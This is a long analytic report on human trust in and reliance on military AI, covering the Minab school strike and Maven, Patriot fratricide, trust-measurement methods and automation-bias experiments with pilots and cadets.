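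On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. Most reports say at least 120 of the dead were children. Egypt Independent reported that the Pentagon's investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

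Leaks have produced several explanations for the Minab school strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times finding that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected.

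In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review of the strike on an Iranian school, who blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report, but it appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

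Software and people can both contribute to a mistaken strike. Software can propose a site from an old record, and a person can approve it without checking for newer images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is wrong to treat the two as alternatives, and its own reporting is consistent with both contributing. Recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but a reviewer with only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

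The leaks describe two different human errors. If a reviewer accepted a recommendation because Maven had made it, that was automation bias. If officials dismissed alerts to save time, they were ignoring the machine, and a course on the dangers of trusting AI would not have helped. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry found. Connecting the databases might bring a forgotten note to someone's attention, but it will not make a commander in a hurry act on it.

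Air Force Times cites Pentagon test data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects in images about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures may not explain what happened at Minab, where the more likely problem was a record that nobody had updated. Such a record could mislead an excellent analyst as easily as a poor algorithm.

The other case from the same war ended without deaths. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo and wrongly identified it as components for nuclear weapons. US forces prepared to board the ship, but officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding. CNN first reported the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed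 AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Other outlets' reports all go back to CNN and do not confirm it independently.

If the story is accurate, it shows that people can rely on a computer's output without knowing it. Patriot crews knew that a computer had classified the track, but a commander who reads an intelligence report may not know that a chatbot helped to write it, and so has no reason to check it more carefully than any other report. Training that commander to calibrate trust in AI would help little unless the report disclosed how the analyst had used AI.

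### What accidents cannot show

The Patriot's failure rate depends on what one counts. Hawley counts two engagements of friendly aircraft out of 11, or 18 percent. The other nine were apparently successful interceptions of Iraqi missiles, according to figures in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Ding counts three incidents in 12, or 25 percent, because he includes a case in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar after it locked on to his jet. The same losses would be a tiny fraction of all friendly flights within range of a Patriot.

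None of these figures shows how often operators relied on the machine correctly. When a crew rightly trusts Patriot's classification of a missile, the engagement is recorded as a success for the weapon. The records may omit a crew that doubts a false track and holds fire, since there is no wreckage and no inquiry. Nobody outside the military can calculate Maven's error rate from one school among 13,000 strikes, because they don't know how many other targets were wrong or how many bad recommendations analysts rejected.

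Inquiries also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. The Army's board wanted the tactical director in the F/A-18 case reprimanded for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the evidence looked clear only to people who already knew there was no Iraqi missile. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no discipline was warranted. Reports cite "human error" as often as they do partly because of who writes them. Ding observes that military operators usually staff such boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

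It is even harder to know what people would have done without the machine. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, but Iraq fired no more of them, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Without Maven, planners might have used the same old record and attacked the school at Minab anyway, or they might have had fewer targets that day and time to find the analyst's note. Deciding between these possibilities requires a comparison group, which experiments on automation bias can provide by giving the same decisions to people with and without a machine's advice.

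## How is trust in a machine measured, and what changes it?

Accident investigators can only infer how much a crew trusted its weapon. In an experiment, researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, count how often they use it, and track their eyes or heartbeat while they use it. These methods often give different results, so a claim that a new display "increased trust" means little unless it specifies the method.

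### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to measure trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of the 14-item Trust Perception Scale, which Schaefer developed in 2016. People rate qualities such as a robot's dependability or predictability from 0 to 100. The scale captures only what they are able and willing to report. Webb and Hunt also warn that people picture robots differently and may interpret the same question differently. Two soldiers who both rate a driverless truck 80 for dependability may expect different things of it.

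Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used a version of this scale in an F-16 simulator. Both work for CAE, a company that sells military training. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots, and the other half had almost no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences, while a tablet in the cockpit showed the system's confidence that each radar signal came from a real target and not a decoy. After each mission, participants rated the aircraft on 12 items. Scores on the positively worded items rose and fell together so closely that a single number captured 72 percent of their variation. The questions apparently measured general approval of the aircraft, so they would have been little use for identifying someone who found the aircraft reliable but hard to predict.

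A questionnaire filled in after a mission gives a single score, even though trust may have risen and then collapsed during the mission. Scielzo and Lin therefore put a five-point trust rating on a tablet, which blinked if the participant had not answered for 45 seconds. The live ratings agreed moderately well with the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). But rating the machine gives a busy pilot one more task, and frequent reminders to think about trust could change how much the pilot trusts the machine.

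The simplest behavioural measure is the compliance rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that a person follows. It records what people do, which is what matters in a mission, but not why they do it. A pilot may follow advice because she believes it, because she has no time to check it, or because her orders require it.

Bodily signals can be measured without asking the pilot anything. Konaev and colleagues mention recordings of brain activity and software that classifies facial expressions. Scielzo and Lin used the EmotiBit, a sensor worn on the wrist, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with its wireless connection, and they got usable heart data only from the pilots. The pilots' heart rates differed between the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a message telling them whether they had been right about a target. The difference was statistically significant but less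 than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely readings are spread. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because news of having bombed a decoy could change a pilot's heart rate, whatever the pilot thought of the machine.

Eye tracking looks more useful. If a pilot rarely looks at a machine that is handling a task, he probably trusts it. But he may just be busy, so researchers need to know what else he had to do.

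### Why trust and reliance come apart

In the F-16 simulator, participants' live trust ratings had no significant relationship with how often they followed the system's recommendations. Their questionnaire scores did correlate with compliance, at 0.48, but that leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

People can trust a machine highly but seldom rely on it. A pilot who thinks an automatic landing system is excellent may still land by hand to stay in practice, or because she is confident she can do it better. Rules can also keep people from relying on a machine they trust. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new permissions and doctrine as well as training.

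People also use machines they distrust, as when a soldier leads a driverless convoy under orders while thinking it dangerous. An experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory came close to reproducing this. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four simple cockpit-like jobs at once: responding to warning lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. When the predicted workload rose too high, software either offered to take over a job or took it over without the aviator's approval.

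Trust scores across all the measures combined were lower when the software took over by itself. Vogl and colleagues conclude that forced handovers inflated reliance on the automation while the aviators kept watching the tasks it had taken over. But when the researchers tested the seven measures separately, they found a significant difference between the two kinds of handover in only one, the time aviators spent looking at the fuel tanks while the software was managing them. A study that measured only questionnaire answers and the share of time the automation was in use would have missed the effect. Because only one measure stood out, researchers should repeat the experiment before the Army bases a cockpit design on it.

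### Measuring whether reliance was right

A compliance rate cannot show whether someone was right to comply. To find out, an experimenter can have people answer a question alone, show them the machine's answer, and let them change their mind. Two rates then describe how well they relied on it:

Switching rate = cases in which the person switched to the machine's answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the machine right

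Holding rate = cases in which the person kept the original answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the machine wrong

Researchers who study AI advice call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In an invented example, two analysts each judge whether 100 images show a missile launcher or a lorry, and their first answers are right and wrong on the same images.

| First answers | Images | Analyst A | Analyst B |
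|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst and machine both right | 62 | keeps all 62 | keeps all 62 |
| Analyst wrong, machine right | 20 | switches in 15 | switches in 10 |
| Analyst right, machine wrong | 10 | holds firm in 4 | holds firm in 9 |
| Both wrong | 8 | stays wrong in all 8 | stays wrong in all 8 |
| Correct final answers | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Analyst A has a switching rate of 15 ÷ 20, or 75 percent, and a holding rate of 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent. Analyst B's rates are 50 and 90 percent. Both finish with 81 correct answers, up from 72 when working alone, but they need opposite training because A gives way too easily and B is too stubborn. Both score slightly below the machine alone, which was right 82 times. Someone who always switched and held at the right moments would have scored 92.

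The two rates can be calculated only if the right answers are known and the person answers before seeing the machine's answer. Maven doesn't meet the second condition, because its yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks. If the machine is rarely wrong, the holding rate depends on very few cases, and these are the ones that matter most. A missed launcher and a destroyed farm lorry also count as equally bad in these rates. Even so, the rates are far more informative than a trust score, and experimenters need no equipment except a record of answers to calculate them.

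### Disposition, situation and experience

Psychologists divide trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the stakes or how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from experience with the machine in use and others like it. A sailor may arrive on a ship inclined to trust computers, trust its automated gun less when friendly helicopters are nearby, and stop trusting it after two false alarms.

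Konaev and colleagues cite a large international survey in which younger adults trusted AI more than older ones. They point out that if each new generation is more trusting, resistance in the armed forces will fade as older personnel retire, but if people become warier with age, commanders will always tend to be more sceptical than their troops. Perhaps neither explanation applies to professionals. Scielzo and Lin's pilots were on average 17 years older than their novices, yet reported a greater tendency to trust technology. Decades of flying with autopilots may have taught them to, or people who dislike machines may be less likely to become fighter pilots.

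Some traits affect how well people work with a machine, whatever they think of it. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reviewed US Army experiments and found that video-game experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention repeatedly affected performance. It concluded that training and decision aids should suit the individual.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that learned trust matters most. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 11 experiments with 10 studies that correlated trust with other factors. The average correlation was a modest 0.26. In the experiments, the researchers' changes shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust. Features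 of the environment had a moderate one, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person made a difference.

Each average combines very different factors, so 0.71 is not the effect of reliability alone. There were also few studies, so the weak result for personal characteristics may only mean that researchers had seldom examined them. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* and found several further influences on trust.

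### The autonomous squad member

Even if performance matters most, a robot's explanations might still help soldiers to judge it. The US Department of Defense paid for a series of experiments to test this with a simulated robot called the Autonomous Squad Member, a small vehicle that carries an infantry squad's supplies and finds its own way to a meeting point.

The researchers designed its display around the three parts of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes four versions, each adding to the one before:

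1. The first showed the robot's location, goal and supplies, what it had detected around it, and what it took the squad to be doing.
2. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time or fuel.
3. The third added predictions, including when it would arrive and what resources it would use.
4. The fourth added how uncertain the information was.

In the main test in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while watching a virtual landscape for threats. Participants predicted the robot's actions better with the third display than with either simpler one. They also understood its reasons better than with the second display, even though that display already stated the reason. Apparently, knowing where a detour leads makes it easier to understand why the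 robot is taking it. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every display.

Trust was also highest with the third display. The choice of display accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust, a worthwhile but modest effect. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) found much the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the same robot, reported in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*.

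According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), most earlier research had used machines that never made mistakes. The last squad-member experiment therefore included errors. Participants watched simulated soldiers and the robot cross a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing. The robot's display always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected results, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

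*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) describes the effect of a robot's errors as "profound and lasting". After seeing an error, participants trusted the robot less and expected it to be less reliable in future, regardless of how much information it displayed. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly while it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of it.

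The extra explanation probably failed to help for two reasons. Wright and colleagues found that it did not improve situation awareness, so participants were no better able to predict when the robot would next go wrong. And an accurate account of a wrong decision confirms that the robot misinterpreted what was happening, which gives people no reason to rely on it next time. However, the laboratory found that more explanation did raise trust when the robot was only collecting or filtering information.

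The trust of people who noticed that the robot had become less reliable was better calibrated than that of people who did not, so the loss of trust should not be treated as a failure of the display. A display that kept trust high after an error would have been dangerous. It is harder to say whether trust recovered too slowly, because a few correct actions are weak evidence that a fault has gone.

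The participants also only watched the robot. They did not depend on it for ammunition or water, and its errors could not hurt them. Trust in the full sense involves exposure to harm, so these experiments measured something closer to an opinion of the robot. Soldiers with more to lose might react more strongly to an error, or might have to keep using the robot regardless.

### When explanations help

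Other military experiments show that what a display explains matters more than how much it explains. In one series, volunteers guided a simulated convoy using RoboLeader, software that recommends route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both of these and the age of the information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency* reports that when participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason made them less likely to accept bad advice and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information removed this benefit, perhaps because people were unsure how to treat an hour-old report of fog.

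The groups that chose worse reported more trust. An evaluation that used only a questionnaire would have picked the wrong display.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, which gave participants information about both routes, the reasons helped little, and they harmed the performance of people who had described themselves as inclined to be complacent about automation. An explanation can lead people to stop checking, especially those who were already reluctant to check.

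Results were better in a project on software that plans the defence of a military base. College students reviewed the software's plans for several uncrewed vehicles and chose which to carry out. They were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw the reasoning, the predicted outcome and the uncertainty together. In a follow-up, adding uncertainty as a separate item again improved the students' decisions but slowed them.

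Vogl and colleagues found that a display with more detail about the automation's state and reasons increased aviators' workload, did not significantly raise their trust, and left them with a poorer understanding of what was happening than a sparser display did. The likely cause is that the aviators had another panel to read while doing four jobs, with no time to spare. They recommend showing little by default and giving pilots more on request.

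These findings fit together reasonably well if the benefit of an explanation depends on having time to use it. A planner choosing between routes has time to read a reason, while a pilot in an emergency may not. But the experiments differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of "transparent", so this is a hypothesis. Testing it would require the same people to use the same display at several levels of workload. The recommendation for Army cockpits goes further than the evidence because the experiment didn't involve any flying.

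### Pilots and AI dogfighting

The best-known military attempt to measure trust in action is the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme uses dogfighting, close combat between aircraft, as a test problem and aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. Breaking Defense reported in April 2024 that AI agents had performed well in dogfighting trials with a real jet. Engineers had to build in safety rules for the violent manoeuvres.

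A dogfight is a good test of trust because the pilot is at real risk, but it leaves no time to fill in questionnaires. In one live-flight experiment, nine pilots managed a wider mission while software appeared to fly their aircraft against an opponent. The researchers recorded how often the pilots switched the autonomy off, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working. These measures tracked the pilots' questionnaire answers well enough to suggest that trust can be measured in flight. The researchers could not tell from them whether a pilot trusted the software too much, too little or about right.

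*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. Pilots experienced live combat manoeuvres that simulated agents seemed to control, while the researchers tracked their gaze, head position, workload and performance. With the attention system, pilots did better at their other tasks, found the work less demanding and trusted the autonomy more.

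The better performance and lower workload are benefits, but the higher trust is hard to judge. To call it calibration, the researchers would need to measure separately how well the autonomy handled each manoeuvre and show that pilots trusted it more when it flew well than when it flew badly. If trust rises equally in both cases, pilots have become less careful.

Flight tests done for other purposes could supply more data. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-examined records from the development of an autonomous two-seat aeroplane to trace how the trust of those involved changed. A safety pilot on board could disengage the autopilot at any time, and each disengagement provided a small behavioural measurement of trust with no extra data collection. Development flights are not controlled experiments, though, so a change in trust may be due to new software, better weather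 or a different pilot.

### First impressions, errors and recovery

Scielzo and Lin studied how trust changes when a machine's advice gets better or worse during a mission. Each mission contained five recommendations. In one, the first three were bad and the last two good, and in another the first three were good and the last two bad. Trust depended on the early advice, averaging 3.8 out of 5 when it was good and 2.4 when it was bad. Later changes in quality made no significant difference, and trust seemed to reset with each new mission.

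If this is right, pilots will underuse a drone for the rest of a sortie if it makes its mistakes early, and will trust it too much if it fails late. But the mission that began well also had more good advice, with three good recommendations out of five compared with two in the other. The paper's description of its design also conflicts with its results about which of two missions had only bad advice. The finding is plausible, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations.

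Distrust might also spread from one machine to others like it, which would be a serious problem for a pilot with several uncrewed wingmen. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes a simulator experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot monitored four drones, one of which behaved erratically in most of the scenarios. The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. Earlier laboratory studies had found that one bad component could lower trust in a whole system, so expertise may protect against this. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons called for replication.

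Researchers have also tried to write the rise and fall of trust as an equation. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, wanted a model in which trust can be quick to lose and slow to gain. They use two formulas, one for when the machine performs below some threshold and one for when it performs above it. In simplified form:

After poor performance: T(next) = αT + γP + κw

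After good performance: T(next) = βT + δP + qw

T is the person's present trust, P is the machine's performance and w stands for outside conditions. α and β set how much present trust carries over, while γ and δ set how strongly performance changes it. Suppose α and β are 1, w has no effect and trust is 60 out of 100. If γ is 1, a failure scored as −10 cuts trust to 50. If δ is 0.25, a success scored as +10 adds 2.5 points, so the machine needs four successes to make up for one failure, whereas one success would be enough in a model with a single formula.

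Williams and colleagues estimated the real values from 51 volunteers who supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors. The volunteers could spread the formation out to search faster or draw it in to detect people more reliably. The researchers then looked for groups of people whose trust changed in similar ways. If such groups exist, software could assign a new operator to one and estimate that person's trust without asking every minute. But the values came from a rescue exercise with no enemy. A soldier who suspects that an opponent has deceived the machine and will do so again may lose trust much faster than these volunteers did.

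### Managing trust during a mission

Armed forces want these estimates so that machines can respond to them. Scielzo and Lin imagine a cockpit display that adjusts how much information it gives when it detects too little or too much trust. Webb and Hunt propose a broader approach for human-robot teams in dangerous places. They call it "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. This can involve rebuilding trust after a mistake, or lowering it because the robot is reaching the limits of its ability.

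A team can reduce the amount of trust it needs to place in a machine. If a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help, a person can take over the decision, so the soldiers don't have to trust the robot's judgement. This works even when nobody knows exactly how much the soldiers trust the robot, but it requires a working radio link and someone with time to take control.

Webb and Hunt's framework has not been tested as a system, and automatic adjustment depends on measurements that are still poor. For example, the software might take a pilot's racing pulse as a sign of distrust and put more explanation on the screen. If the pulse was racing because of an incoming missile, the pilot would have to deal with the extra text when there is less time to read.

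## When do people follow a machine's advice too readily, or not enough?

When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a US aircraft carrier, pilots keep their hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that even elite pilots should sometimes leave a machine alone. Relying heavily on a machine is therefore not an error in itself, and experiments on automation bias usually include planned machine mistakes.

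Researchers call it an error of commission when someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem that the machine did not report.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed (*Automation Bias*). The pilots missed 55 percent of the failures. One event tested whether they would act on a false alert (an error of commission). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots before the flight that a real engine fire would show up on five other indicators. During the flight, the alert system signalled a fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

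Shutting down an engine on weak evidence can be sensible, because an airliner can usually fly on with one engine off, while a real fire could destroy it. But the pilots could have checked the other indicators in a few seconds. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. This is a problem for accident investigators, because an operator may sincerely but wrongly report having checked the evidence.

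### What an aid adds and what it costs

The flights could not show whether pilots would have missed just as much without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required pressing a button. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

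The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no alert on six, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the other six it gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of these on average. Almost a quarter followed all six. Yet students underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its instructions were right 94 percent of the time, but their average estimate was 82 percent. This is another case in which people's reliance on a machine did not match their trust in it.

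Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row comes from subtracting the first row from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students got about 11 responses right that they would otherwise have gotten wrong, and about 6 wrong that they would otherwise have gotten right. At these rates, and counting every error equally, the aid would stop being worth having if it failed on about 20 percent of events, assuming that students treated a worse aid in the same way. If an error on an event where the aid failed were ten times as harmful as any other error, the aid would have to fail on less than about 2.5 percent of events to be worthwhile. Designers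 of a targeting aid need an estimate of this kind because a wrong strike does far more harm than a missed gauge reading.

### Random advice about whom to kill

A more recent pair of experiments looked at advice on using lethal force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people, mostly from a university, a series of eight aerial images. Each appeared for about two thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

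The robot's opinions were random. The researchers programmed it to tell participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was up to them. They also reminded participants that errors could kill children, and they never told participants which answers were right.

People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, but reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases when it disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed.

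These figures allow an estimate of how many right answers people abandoned. It assumes that first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, which is reasonable because it disagreed at random. Let *a* be the share of right first answers that people gave up and *b* the share of wrong ones:

All reversals: 0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583

Right final answers: 0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538

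Solving the two equations gives *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.72. So in 100 disagreements, people started with 72 right answers and gave up 38 of them. They also started with 28 wrong answers and corrected 20, which left them with 54 right. Holbrook and colleagues do not report these figures, which are inferred from the published averages. In the terms used earlier for measuring reliance, the holding rate was about 47 percent and the switching rate about 72 percent. People gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they did not follow the robot blindly, but they could not tell the two apart well enough to gain from advice that was no better than chance.

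In the second experiment, 423 people did the same task online. They reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The reversal rate was 67.9 percent in the group with an animated humanoid, 68.9 percent in the group with a talking machine that had a camera, and 65.1 percent in the group with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. In the first experiment, it also made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. A human appearance therefore adds little, and targeting software with no face or voice could be nearly as persuasive.

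Holbrook and colleagues call these reversals overtrust, and they were, given the machine's real accuracy. But the participants had no way to discover that accuracy. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the second experiment they rated the machine as better at the task than themselves. Switching was reasonable given that belief, but they had assumed without evidence that the machine was competent. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so neither shows that people would have resisted the same bad advice from a person.

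### Knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine advice with human advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the advisers were described as having had "extensive testing and training", and the rest as still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

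People switched their answers most often when a well-trained human advised them. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI system than for a human. Some people apparently expect even unfinished software to do better than an inexperienced analyst.

The best-known result is that people with a moderate level of AI knowledge and experience changed their answers most often after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one score. They estimated that people changed their answers 20 percent of the time at the lowest score, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

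The curve shows how often people switched their answers, whether or not they should have, so a fall from 25 to 16 percent might mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches between a right and a wrong answer were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the top of the curve is weak evidence of what specialists would do.

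### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, the same two researchers and a colleague at the US Military Academy gave the test to 236 cadets there, who took it for a tiny amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. When the AI gave advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of it in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds with good advice, about half the total, in which this error was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting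 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Estimating how often people abandoned right answers requires knowing how often they were right at first. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, cadets gave up about one in ten of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public about one in three. Both figures are rough because practice had no time limit, but they are well below the one in two estimated for people advised by Holbrook's robot.

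The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to believe it was more accurate than people. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made no significant difference. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it could not improve accuracy in this experiment because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often.

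Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected good AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They call this algorithm aversion, but most of these rejections probably came from people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If half the advice was right, cadets would have rejected nearly 90 percent of that half, which is hard to believe of people who were right 77 percent of the time in practice. The experiment provides very little evidence about how often cadets refuse help they need.

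The finding on automation bias is stronger, but the two groups differed in many ways. The public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The cadets had passed a selective admissions process and were much better at the task. Adjusting for practice scores removes some of the difference in skill, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of it. The estimate is also imprecise, since the cadets' odds of following wrong advice, after the adjustments, could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the public's.

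### Australian cadets and labelled targets

Trainee officers in Australia did a task closer to using a weapon. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked them to act as gunners controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In each video clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached the gunner's colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. Participants clicked the mouse to shoot, or let the clip run. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels equally often, and the labels resembled those that image-recognition software puts on a screen.

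In the first round, 54 participants watched clear footage and made the right decision 77.6 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27, who were right 69.4 percent of the time. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The researchers concluded that some of the ethical concern and some of the optimism about such software are premature.

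This does not mean that labels have no effect, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out benefits or harms that would matter a great deal to an army. In one of the two sets of blurred clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was 0.14 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.30. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if different people took part, and the data are compatible with values up to about two standard errors either side, which here means from −0.45 to 0.73. For a gunner who is right 70 percent of the time on average, a correct label could therefore lower that to 60 percent, raise it to 83 percent, or do anything in between.

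In the same blurred clips, the effect of having no label narrowly missed significance (estimate −0.55, standard error 0.31). According to the researchers' model, replacing a wrong label with no label would lower a gunner's chance of correctly shooting a uniformed man with a rifle from 87 to about 70 percent. This effect would be very large, and odd, since it implies that a false label is better than none. Perhaps any label draws attention to the person in the clip, but with 27 participants the result may well be due to chance.

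The analysis could also have hidden an effect of the labels. In half of the clips, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, which many participants mistook for a weapon. In the clear version, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 percent for the rifle and 32 percent for the camera. A correct label would have been most useful for the camera, but the researchers estimated one average effect of labels for each set of clips, without separating the camera from the rifle.

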